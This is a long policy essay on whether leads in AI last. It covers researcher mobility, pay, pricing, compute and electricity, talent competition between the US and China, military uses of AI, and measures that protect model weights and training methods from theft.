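Methods also leak, which limits how long a company benefits from hiring someone who knows them. 智能涌现 reports that some candidates begin describing their team's methods at the interview. It credits Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024, with quickly improving ByteDance's work on models that handle images and video. According to ChinaTechNews, ByteDance later lost nearly 70 specialists from its main model team in a year, about 30 of them to Tencent.

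### The eight authors of the Transformer

Google has lost exclusive control of important knowledge both by publishing it and when the people who had it left. In June 2017, eight of its researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, a neural network design that lets a model relate every word in a passage to every other word. The design runs efficiently on large numbers of chips, and nearly all the language models discussed so far use some version of it.

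Any competitor could read Google's 2017 paper introducing the Transformer. OpenAI released its first GPT model a year later, and the T stands for "Transformer". TOTM's *AI's Scientific Ethos and the Moat That Wouldn't Hold* argues that the norms of AI research make it hard for any company to keep such a discovery to itself for long.

Because of those norms, companies that forbid publication have to pay researchers more. Schneier and Sanders cite studies in which people accept salaries about 20 percent lower for research jobs that allow publication than for similar jobs that forbid it. By that measure, a researcher who would accept $400,000 from a company that lets them publish would want $500,000 from one that doesn't. Companies can afford the difference, and the leading developers now publish much less than Google did in 2017. Google published the Transformer, so its spread is not evidence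 that secrecy would have failed.

By 2023 all eight authors had left as well. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar started two AI companies together, Jakob Uszkoreit started a biotechnology company, and Illia Polosukhin started a company that became a blockchain business. Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI.

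The eighth, Noam Shazeer, is one of the two engineers Patel imagined Google copying a million times. Shazeer left in 2021 to found Character.AI, a chatbot company. Google could not copy him, so in 2024 it brought him back as part of a licensing deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Schneier and Sanders call such deals "reverse-acquihires", in which a large company takes a start-up's best staff without buying the start-up. According to 钟, Shazeer left again in June 2026, less than two years after his return, to join OpenAI. Google still has the Transformer and everything it built with it, but other companies have the Transformer too.

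### What the pay records show

Stories about a few famous researchers may not represent the rest of the field. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. They matched researchers' academic papers to confidential Census Bureau records of each person's employer and quarterly earnings. They counted people as AI researchers if they had published more in AI than in any other field.

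The share of these researchers who worked in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. In 2015 dollars, pay at the 99th percentile in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while at universities it rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to about $1.55 million. Among scientists in general, it grew by 75 percent.

The study includes about 18,000 AI researchers who worked in industry between 2011 and 2021, so its top 1 percent is about 180 people. That is close to the recruiter's guess for China, though the two numbers measure different things.

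After 2017, researchers under 40 left universities more often for companies that had at least 1,000 employees and were at least 20 years old. The annual rate rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while moves to younger or smaller companies stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues connect this with the Transformer, which gave an advantage to companies that already had data and computers. Part of the increase may come from how the economists defined older companies. If they measured a company's age at the time of each move, Google, founded in 1998, would have joined that group in 2018. But that would not explain why the total number of moves rose.

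The economists also compared researchers who moved from a university to a company with researchers who moved between universities, so that everyone in the comparison had changed jobs. Three years later, those who had gone into industry were publishing 64 percent fewer papers a year than would be expected from the comparison, and their patents were up by 530 percent. They earned 63 percent more. The two groups had followed similar paths before they moved, which is some evidence against the possibility that industry attracted researchers who were already planning to stop publishing.

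Companies have been paying for knowledge and then keeping more of it private. A patent publishes an invention but lets its owner stop others from using it. The norms that led Google's researchers to publish the Transformer seem to weaken once researchers leave universities, which counts against the idea that companies cannot keep their knowledge private.

The records end in 2021, before ChatGPT and Meta's offers, and they leave out unexercised stock options. Top pay today is probably much higher. The study also misses researchers who never published, who may include some of the people who know most about training large models.

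### Stars or teams

Schneier and Sanders think companies are wasting this money. They say the bidding rests on the old software legend of the "10x engineer", who achieves ten times as much as a colleague. They cite a study of scientific publishing from 1900 to 2011, in which papers by larger teams had more impact, even after accounting for self-citation. They also point out that dozens or thousands of people contributed to CRISPR gene editing, AlphaFold and the detection of gravitational waves. They argue that a well-designed institution keeps producing after any one person leaves.

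The publishing study is weaker evidence than it looks. Promising projects attract more people and more money, so a larger team may be partly a sign of a good idea rather than its cause. The German dismissals suggest that stars matter more than other scientists, but mainly because the stars attracted good colleagues. This partly supports Schneier and Sanders, because a star's value then depends on the team that gathers around them.

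Companies seem to understand the value of hiring people in groups. Meta hired eight people from OpenAI, and a reverse-acquihire brings over a group that already works well together. Schneier and Sanders are right that such a group has to stay together to be worth much. A laboratory that loses as many scientists as it hires has to keep explaining its methods to newcomers, while those who leave explain them to its competitors.

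### Three predictions

People are therefore still a company's scarce asset, but that may change. Patel and Rudolf give different answers about what would protect a company if labour could be copied as easily as a file, and the economics of complementary assets implies another.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on automated firms, Patel expects the protection to come from industry-specific intellectual property and data. In his example of self-driving cars, General Motors can hire as many Tesla engineers as it likes, or one day run copies of equally good ones, but short of theft it cannot get Tesla's driving software or the millions of hours of driving that trained it. The exception for theft matters a good deal, because driving software is a model that a competitor can steal like any other, and the data are also a file. A thief still cannot copy next year's data, which Tesla will collect because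 its cars are on the road.

Rudolf expects capital to matter most, because it could buy as much talent as its owner wanted.

A third view comes from the economist David Teece, who in 1986 tried to explain why inventors so often fail to profit from their inventions. He argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets that are hard to copy. One of his cases was EMI, the British company that introduced the CT scanner. The invention won a Nobel Prize, but within about eight years of entering the American market, EMI had dropped out of the scanner business. Competitors such as General Electric could copy the scanner, and they already had the sales staff, training and repair services that hospitals needed.

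### Prices and revenue

A leader that can charge more than its followers still has some advantage over them. In January 2025, DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output from R1, while OpenAI charged $60, about 27 times as much, for the same amount from o1, a model of similar ability. The gap narrowed after OpenAI released a better model, o3, in April and cut o3's price by 80 percent to $8 in June. DeepSeek had not taken OpenAI's customers, but competition had probably eliminated much of the profit OpenAI could earn on each token.

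A company with a better model can still charge more for it when mistakes are expensive. Suppose a failed attempt by a model wastes an hour of an engineer's time, worth $75. If the better model is 10 percentage points less likely to fail, it saves an average of $7.50 per task, so a customer should be willing to pay several dollars more per task to use it. A cheaper model is enough when mistakes matter less, as in translating a restaurant menu. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) describes the size of the market for "good enough" AI as one of the main uncertainties in the industry.

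Estimates of how much open-weight models are used depend on whose use is counted. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models through one account, reported that open-weight models produced about a third of its tokens by late 2025. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in a mid-2025 survey that they handled only 13 percent of companies' AI work, down from 19 percent six months earlier. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably more willing than most to try a cheaper model. Open-weight models' share of revenue is also much smaller than their share of tokens. If they cost a tenth as much per token, a third of the tokens would bring in about 5 percent of the revenue. Both figures are about a year old, and open-weight models have improved a lot since.

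A more recent test is Anthropic's revenue, which rose from nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, then rose by about 48 percent to $17 billion in the third. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that growth slowed because of competition from OpenAI and from cheaper models, many of them Chinese.

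OpenAI's revenue also grew by nearly 50 percent that quarter, to $10 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits new models, agents and "aggressive price cuts". But OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the same quarter, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), so it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. Its growth then seems to have stalled. Its annualized sales were about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

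Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, so their totals are not directly comparable. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole sale, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through partners. If a customer spent $100 and the cloud company kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI might report $80. Anthropic's revenue lead is therefore smaller than it looks, but the difference in accounting probably doesn't explain all $7 billion of it.

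These results support Rudolf only in part. AI now takes an enormous amount of capital. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute, and $70 billion of that, roughly a year's revenue at its current rate, is due before September 2027. But Anthropic was founded only in 2021, and it has overtaken an older rival. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. Investors gave it that money because it had good researchers and a good model. Meta started with far more money and still could not simply buy the lead. For now, talented researchers can attract capital at least as easily as wealthy companies can recruit them. Rudolf's prediction is about a time when AI can replace the talent, so this evidence does not refute it.

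As Teece's account would predict, the owners of capital and infrastructure are doing well in any case. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute, and all three also resell its models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion (Milwaukee Sun, *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*). If Anthropic loses its lead to OpenAI, Amazon's stake will lose value, but somebody will still need the data centres.

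The evidence on customers is less clear. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, but that switching suppliers remains difficult. It puts Anthropic's share of the corporate market for coding models at 54 percent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has become part of the systems these companies use to test and release software, so replacing it would mean changing those systems too. Yet OpenAI's revenue from businesses doubled in one quarter, according to 凤凰网. Some of that money must have come from new customers, and some companies probably pay for both, but the growth suggests that the difficulty of switching slows competitors without keeping them out.

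Patel's prediction is the hardest to test because developers rarely reveal what data they have or how much it helps. Anthropic seems to expect that none of these assets will be enough. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, the company's main plan is to have AI build its own successors, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

### When every competitor rents the same model

Most companies will never train a frontier model; they rent one, and their competitors can do the same. Suppose two chipmakers each spend $10 million designing a chip, and one starts using a model that cuts the cost to $6 million. That company can keep the $4 million as profit or lower its prices to win customers. Once the other chipmaker rents the same model, its costs also fall to $6 million. If the two compete for the same buyers, prices will fall until the buyers get most of the savings. Neither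 chipmaker is then ahead, but both have to keep paying for the model because either would fall behind without it.

According to theories of business strategy, a resource gives a company a lasting advantage when it is valuable, rare, and hard to imitate or replace. A model that competitors can also rent is valuable but not rare. Adopting new models early still helps for a while, and a company that is always a few months ahead could stay slightly more profitable for years. That advantage would come from the people who put the models to work, since competitors eventually get the same models.

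In *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified about 2,000 of the most cited AI scientists and traced some 22,000 of their former students and junior researchers to jobs in the United States. Companies that hired these people became 8 to 13 percent more productive, and the effect grew over time. The study describes its data as preliminary, and companies that were about to improve anyway may have found it easier to hire them. Baviskar and colleagues also cite earlier work that found hiring AI workers in general had no significant effect on productivity, so the benefit may be limited to people with unusual training.

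They also found that the largest technology companies had not taken a disproportionate share of these graduates, who had spread across many industries. Akcigit and colleagues' finding that young researchers are moving to large, established companies can still be true, because a bank or a drug company can easily have 1,000 employees and 20 years of history.

A company can also give a rented model data that its competitors lack. The first chipmaker may have ten years of records showing which designs failed and why. If it lets the model search those records, or pays to train a private version on them, it gets better designs than a competitor using the same model without the records. This is Patel's argument about data, and it may apply better to companies that use models than to those that make them.

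That advantage lasts only while the records stay private. A supplier that trained its model on the engineers' corrections could sell the engineers' expertise to the other chipmaker. In their contracts with businesses, the large developers generally promise not to train on customers' data by default. A company whose main advantage is its data could benefit more from that promise than from a lower price.

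A supplier might also decide to compete with its customers. Gertz and Kilcrease list internal use as one of four ways for a developer to earn money from a model, alongside sales to businesses, consumers and governments. Patel asks why a company that could copy any worker would pay another firm's mark-up, and whether the first fully automated firm would take over the whole economy. He thinks companies would probably grow much larger, because copies can coordinate more easily than people can. But he also expects a limit, because a company that plans everything internally may stop noticing that its plans are bad, while one that sells to customers finds out when it loses money. For now, the leading developers also have a reason to keep selling access to their models, because they have promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of compute and need customers to help pay for it.

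## What happens to advantage between states?

A company that loses access to a rented model can usually rent another. A state that relies on a foreign supplier has more at stake, because the supplier is subject to a government that may become an enemy. Analysts of international competition mostly accept that AI models and methods spread quickly, but they disagree about what will then make one state stronger than another.

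Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state's power will depend on its AI chips. It used to depend on wealth and population, but a large group of capable AI agents can rival a skilled workforce, "effectively turning capital into labor". A country of five million people could in principle buy enough chips to run ten million agents, though it could never put ten million engineers to work, however rich it was.

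Rehman thinks people will remain decisive. He wants the United States to keep its own AI researchers, attract foreign ones and draw talent away from its rivals, and he considers this "far more consequential" than keeping track of chips and models.

A third view is that the advantage goes to whoever uses AI best. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army researcher, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that AI ideas now spread too fast for any country to own them, so the country that puts them into service first will win. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and are not aiming for AGI.

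These inputs depend on one another. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* points out that chips are useless without electricity, and that both are useless without people who can build and run AI systems.

| Input | United States | China | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's new AI compute | 72% | About 10% | Since 2022 | Bogaart and colleagues |
| Electricity used by data centres | 184–231 TWh | 140 TWh | 2024 | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
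| Science and engineering doctorates a year | About 40,000 | 77,000 | 2025 (projected) | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Share of top AI researchers its universities produce | 18% | About 50% | Published in 2025 | Rehman |
| Share of top AI researchers who work there | 42% | 28% | 2022 | Modern War Institute |

### Chips and power stations

The United States has far more chips than China, and its companies are spending far more to get others. According to Chan, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that by October, their plans for the year totaled as much as $740 billion.

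China is making more of its own chips. Chinese suppliers had nearly 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had 90 percent or more before 2023. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese company, plans to deliver 500,000. Even if each of these chips matched an Nvidia H100, together they would equal only about a twelfth of the 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI had already counted worldwide.

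China's advantage is electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80 percent of it solar and wind. Solar panels and wind turbines produce much less than their full capacity on average, but even at a fifth of capacity, the new plants would supply 108 gigawatts, about ten times what all the world's AI chips needed at the start of 2026. American developers, by contrast, increasingly warn that they are running short of power.

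A country can use spare electricity to make up for weaker chips. Huawei connects hundreds of its chips into a single system that is powerful but uses more energy than an American one would for the same work. This trade-off is reasonable in China, which has power to spare, but would be a poor one where power is scarce. Electricity still can't replace chips that China doesn't have, and Chan identifies the capacity of China's most advanced chip factories as the main bottleneck.

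The evidence supports what Hendrycks and colleagues claim about how much work a country's AI can do, but not what they claim about how long its lead lasts. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier with a small fraction of the compute. National chip totals are also a poor guide to who benefits, because an agent running in Virginia may be working for a company in Munich. The United States earns money from that agent and could switch it off in a dispute, but the German company gets the work it does. Chips replace only the labour that models can do, so their claim about population is still mostly a prediction.

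### Researchers and borders

Rehman's essay appeared on 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1. Dotterrer cites an analysis of R1's roughly 200 authors, which found that nearly all had attended Chinese universities and almost half had studied only in China. DeepSeek built R1 with far fewer chips than its American competitors had, which supports Rehman's belief that talented people matter. But his remedy is limited, because American universities could not have kept the researchers who had never come to them.

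The American share of leading AI researchers fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while China's rose from 11 to 28 percent. The American share could have fallen without researchers leaving the United States. If the worldwide number of leading researchers grew by 40 percent over those years, the United States had about as many in 2022 as in 2019. The figures are also four years old and predate the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT.

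Rehman's best example of a missed opportunity is Russia. More than 100,000 information technology specialists are thought to have left the country soon after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Biden administration proposed easing visa rules for those with advanced degrees, but most of the emigrants went to Central Asia or to neighbours such as Georgia and Armenia, largely because Western countries would not give them visas. Russia has since won some of them back with cheap mortgages and exemptions from military service. Probably few of the emigrants were elite AI researchers, so the case is better evidence of how easily a country can miss a chance to recruit than of what the chance was worth.

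The United States has been trying to make it more expensive to hire foreigners. In September 2025 President Trump ordered a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which employers use to bring in highly skilled workers. A federal judge struck it down on 8 June 2026, ruling that it was a tax Congress had not authorised, and an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling on 24 July (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). In August the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a separate charge of $103,265 on applications that count towards the annual limit on these visas.

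Trump then extended the original order to 21 September 2027, according to *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Anderson notes that the courts had already blocked the fee (*Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026).

A fee of this size would hardly deter Anthropic, which spends more than that per employee every month, but it would matter much more to a start-up hiring a recent graduate. Uncertainty may also do damage. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a survey in which 60 percent of non-citizens with AI doctorates working in the United States reported significant immigration difficulties, and many said these made them more likely to leave.

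China has instead made it harder for people to leave. Since 15 September 2026, the authorities have been able to impose exit bans on anyone they suspect of endangering the country's industry or technology by breaking its rules on exports or technology sales (*Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026). AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) confirms that the restrictions are in force.

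The limits on AI researchers are less certain because the evidence for them comes from press reports. Bloomberg reported in May that leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval to travel abroad. In late September, it reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, according to 정승필 (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24.

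If these reports are right, China lets its companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download but will not let some of the engineers who made the models travel abroad. That makes sense if the engineers know things the weights do not contain, such as the "recipe" for the next model. But the restrictions may also hurt Chinese research. German physicists and chemists became less productive when they lost co-authors at other universities, and Chinese researchers who cannot travel may lose some of the same contact. Those already abroad may also hesitate to return if they might not be able to leave again.

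### Putting models to work

A country can invent something and still lose the benefit to a rival that uses it better. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize chips, but they also give the example of the tank, which Britain introduced in the First World War and Germany used more systematically in the Second.

Dotterrer thinks AI makes this more likely because a rival can reproduce a breakthrough within months or even weeks. Weeks is too short for most frontier models, since recent estimates put the lag at three to eight months, and the leading companies publish less than they used to. But even a lag of months can matter less than a slow bureaucracy. Suppose a follower gets each new model four months after the leader. If the leader's army takes a year to put a model into service and the follower's takes two months, the follower's soldiers will be using six-month-old technology while the leader's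 use technology that is a year old.

A leader can respond by integrating new models quickly. The US Department of Defense has told its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release. If they do, a follower that gets equivalent models four months later will stay at least about three months behind, however quickly it acts. The follower can get ahead only if it integrates models more than four months faster than the leader does.

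Fast adoption also depends on people, though not the same people who invent the models. Dotterrer argues that fitting a general model to a military problem requires tacit knowledge of both the problem and the organisation. For example, an officer who has run supply convoys may know which records are unreliable, which an outside software engineer would have to find out. The US Army trains officers in AI for this reason, but those in its AI Scholars programme have had worse promotion outcomes than officers in general because their studies take up the years in which they should be completing the assignments required for promotion. This can drive out the people who know how to use a model, even if the model is excellent.

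China's progress in adoption is harder to measure. Chan reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, and that the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Neither figure shows how much Chinese factories or offices gain from AI. Many of the downloads are by foreigners, who benefit from using the models. The American company Airbnb, for example, cuts its costs by relying heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. If advantage comes from using AI, a country that gives its models away also helps its rivals.

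The idea that adoption matters has spread to Washington. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) gives integrating AI into the economy the same weight as inventing it. Its commission included executives from Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic, who would profit from wider adoption, though that doesn't make its conclusion wrong.

### Three states with good models

A state with the best model and the most chips gains from both. Its model does more work per chip, and the state can assign thousands of copies to improving the next model before rivals match the current one.

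Such a lead may also be dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain a decisive advantage, by disrupting its training runs or, in extreme cases, attacking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In the past, states sometimes attacked people instead. Rehman attributes the 2020 killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist, to Israel. A trained model would still exist after a researcher was killed, but its copies could not run if the chips were destroyed.

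Suppose a rival obtains the leader's model but has fewer chips. If compute is divided as it has been between the United States and China since 2022, the rival has about a seventh as much as the leader. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, with c equal to 1, the rival's output would be about 2 percent of the leader's if it used a model it trained itself and 14 percent if it used the copy.

The rival may do better than 14 percent, because the leader's later copies partly repeat the work of its earlier ones. If progress grows with the square root of research effort, one of the relationships that growth economists consider, a rival with a seventh as many copies makes about 38 percent as much progress. A rival that is short of chips can also give copies to its code-breakers and weapons designers before its call centres. But the stolen model will fall behind unless the rival steals again or makes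 its own improvements. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the best models will manage tasks ten times as long after a year.

A small state that only downloads open-weight models can still get a lot from them. Suppose it has 3,000 suitable chips, each instance needs 30, and each instance serves 50 agents. It can run 5,000 agents, which might be enough for its tax office, hospitals and ministries. Training a model would be a poor use of those chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in training, the final training run for a model like Kimi K2.5 would take

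5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 56 days

The experiments would take much longer than the final run. Final runs used only 12.3 percent of research and development compute at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. With the same split, the whole project would last between eight and fifteen months and produce a model that was already available for the state to download when the project began.

*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, similarly argues that the United States and China are in a contest for the frontier that other states cannot win and do not need to enter, because open-weight models give them most of what they need. This is convincing for a tax office, whose work does not get harder when another country's model improves, but less so for defence. A small state that relies on open-weight models gets a new hacking model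 on the same day as every criminal who wants to use it, so it does not get the few months' warning that customers of the best closed models may have.

### Hackers, drones and submarines

In cyber operations, the model supplies much of the capability. It can now do much of the work of finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and moving through the victim's network. UK AISI found that Moonshot's open-weight K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks, so anyone with enough chips can have that skill. A state still needs to know which systems are worth attacking and what will happen if it shuts one down, and real networks may have defenders who notice the attack. But a state doesn't need shipyards or other heavy industry to carry out these attacks, and its supply of chips limits how many targets it can attack at once more than whether it can attack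 at all.

Choosing targets for air strikes takes surprisingly little computing. Späth reports that the Maven Smart System, which combines Palantir's software with Anthropic's Claude, helped American planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets in 24 hours in February 2026. In earlier tests, a team of 20 people using Maven worked as fast as a 2,000-person team from the 2003 Iraq war. The military's AI use peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day.

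That is about a thousandth of the 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI seemed to have the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models at the time, so at the same rate the campaign would have needed around 500. This figure is very rough, because the two counts may not include the same kinds of tokens, but it suggests that a rival with a copied model would run short of satellites to supply the images, and of aircraft and missiles to hit the targets, before it ran short of chips.

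A list of targets can also be wrong. One strike in the campaign killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

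Drones need only fairly simple factories. Advanced Ukrainian drones carry a camera and a small computer that can lock onto a target and follow it, so they keep working when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. More than 200 Ukrainian companies help make AI-powered drones. In April 2026, the Ukrainian army captured an enemy position using only unmanned machines, which Späth describes as a first in military history.

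Each of these drones also carries a copy of its model towards the enemy. China spent years trying to match American stealth aircraft even after it obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. By contrast, an army that recovers a drone with unprotected weights could copy its model exactly in an afternoon. To build more drones, it would still need motors, batteries and cameras, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that many states depend on Chinese manufacturers for key drone parts.

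Aircraft and submarines are at the other extreme. A copied model would not have given the Soviet Union the milling machines it lacked for quiet submarine propellers. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this limit even for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. If such an AI designed a missile defence, a country could build the weapon only as fast as its industry allowed, and would also have to test it and train people to operate it.

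A model could still speed up some of the work. The Gillis attributed much of the difficulty of copying a modern fighter to complexity, and copies of a capable model could search a design for parts that interfere with one another. That would save engineering time and perhaps prevent some failed prototypes. Nobody has yet shown how much of the roughly twenty years China needed for its stealth fighter went to solving such problems.

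### Latecomers and their suppliers

Copied expertise is therefore most useful to a latecomer that already has factories, as Germany did when it set out to match the *Dreadnought*. China is in a similar position in much of manufacturing today, so a model that supplied missing engineering skill would probably help China more than a country with good engineers but little industry. A poor country with neither could use the model to improve its public services and hacking long before it could build a submarine.

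Latecomers may be regaining in software the "advantage of backwardness" that the Gillis thought had disappeared from advanced weapons. A latecomer can download a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. But its neighbours can download the same model, so doing this narrows its gap with the leaders without giving it a lead over states at its own level.

It also leaves the latecomer dependent on foreign suppliers, and how serious that is depends on what they supply. A foreign company can cut off a rented model in a day. Downloaded weights keep working regardless of the supplier, but they fall further behind every month if it stops publishing new ones. Chips keep working for years, but a state that cannot buy more cannot run many more copies. A cautious government could rent the best model for everyday work and keep a downloaded one on its own chips in case it loses access.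 Späth calls this kind of choice "managed dependency", because full independence is unrealistic for almost every state.

The largest powers depend on suppliers too. Späth cites an estimate that TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes 92 percent of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC uses machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and those machines rely on American parts. China refines about 90 percent of the rare earth metals that the electronics industry needs.

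Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would hurt the West's AI much more than China's, because China is investing heavily in its own chip factories and already has to manage without many of TSMC's best products. If the world's stock of AI compute has been growing as fast as quarterly chip sales, doubling about every nine months, then nine months without new chips would leave a country with roughly half the compute it would otherwise have had. It could still copy its models freely, but it would have less compute to run the copies.

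## Can a lead that can be copied be protected?

A leader can try to make copying its model slow and expensive. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that American AI companies were guarding their secrets no better than an ordinary start-up. Google DeepMind, which perhaps had the best security among them, put itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. According to an indictment, a Google engineer stole AI code by pasting it into Apple's Notes app and saving the notes as PDF files. Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months.

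That period ended in mid-2026. Chinese developers were then only months behind, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. The small gap is consistent with the warning, but good Chinese research and the methods that companies have published could also explain it.

### Guarding the weights

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security for model weights. A company at the first level can probably stop amateurs. At the third, it can stop criminal syndicates and its own disgruntled employees, partly because staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. The fourth level should stop most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking groups, and the fifth should stop even the most capable states' top-priority operations.

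One of the fourth-level measures is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, which uses the size of the file against the thief. Suppose an instance serves 50 agents at 50 tokens a second each, and a token is about four bytes of text. Its answers come to 10,000 bytes a second. If the hardware lets nothing leave faster than that, a thief who takes over the instance will need

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁴ bytes per second = 10⁸ seconds

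or about three years, to send out a one-terabyte model. At 10 gigabits a second it would take 13 minutes. A thief who controlled a thousand instances could do it in 28 hours, but only by sending weights in place of every customer's answer, which somebody would notice.

The limit has to apply to each machine, because a large developer sends out too much data for a company-wide limit to work. The 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI would be about 76 terabytes of text. Some of those tokens never reach customers, so the amount sent out is smaller, but one extra terabyte could still go unnoticed.

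Anthropic introduced an early version of these limits in May 2025, among more than 100 security controls. Another requires two people to approve access to the weights. The company designed the controls to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, so it did not promise that they would stop a determined government.

Anthropic has since gone further. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide programme that began in April, when the company judged that its new Mythos model would attract well-resourced attackers. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic unless someone has specifically allowed it, and fewer people and programs have standing access to the weights. To do this, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training and paused work on most new features. Most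 teams had met their targets by early summer.

The next step would be to run models on networks with no outside connection. In May, Anthropic doubted that this was feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much productivity it would lose, though it had done less about physical security. It says it can't guarantee any particular level of protection against future attackers. Aschenbrenner quotes an unnamed expert who thought that even an all-out private effort would probably fail if China made stealing the weights its top priority. The expert thought that only something close to a government project could succeed.

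Full isolation also conflicts with selling access to a model. RAND points out that customers expect to reach a model online at any time, so a developer can isolate a model much more easily while training it than while selling it.

Anthropic is now giving up time as well as staff. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei announcing that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

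Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead. Suppose a theft would cost the company the whole lead, the chance of one is 50 percent, and nothing else matters. Without the delay, the company keeps two months of its lead on average. With the delay, it has only about 2.6 months left to protect, so it keeps more on average only if the chance of theft falls below about 24 percent, which is a lot to expect from six weeks' work. But the improvements will protect later models too, and a safer model has value even if nobody tries to steal it.

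### Guarding what the staff know

Stealing the training method for the next model means taking much less information than stealing its weights. The weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but the method also exists in code, messages and people's heads, and it can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to obtain such knowledge. The experts consulted for the paper thought that exploiting people, for instance by getting an employee to talk, was highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to the best state agencies.

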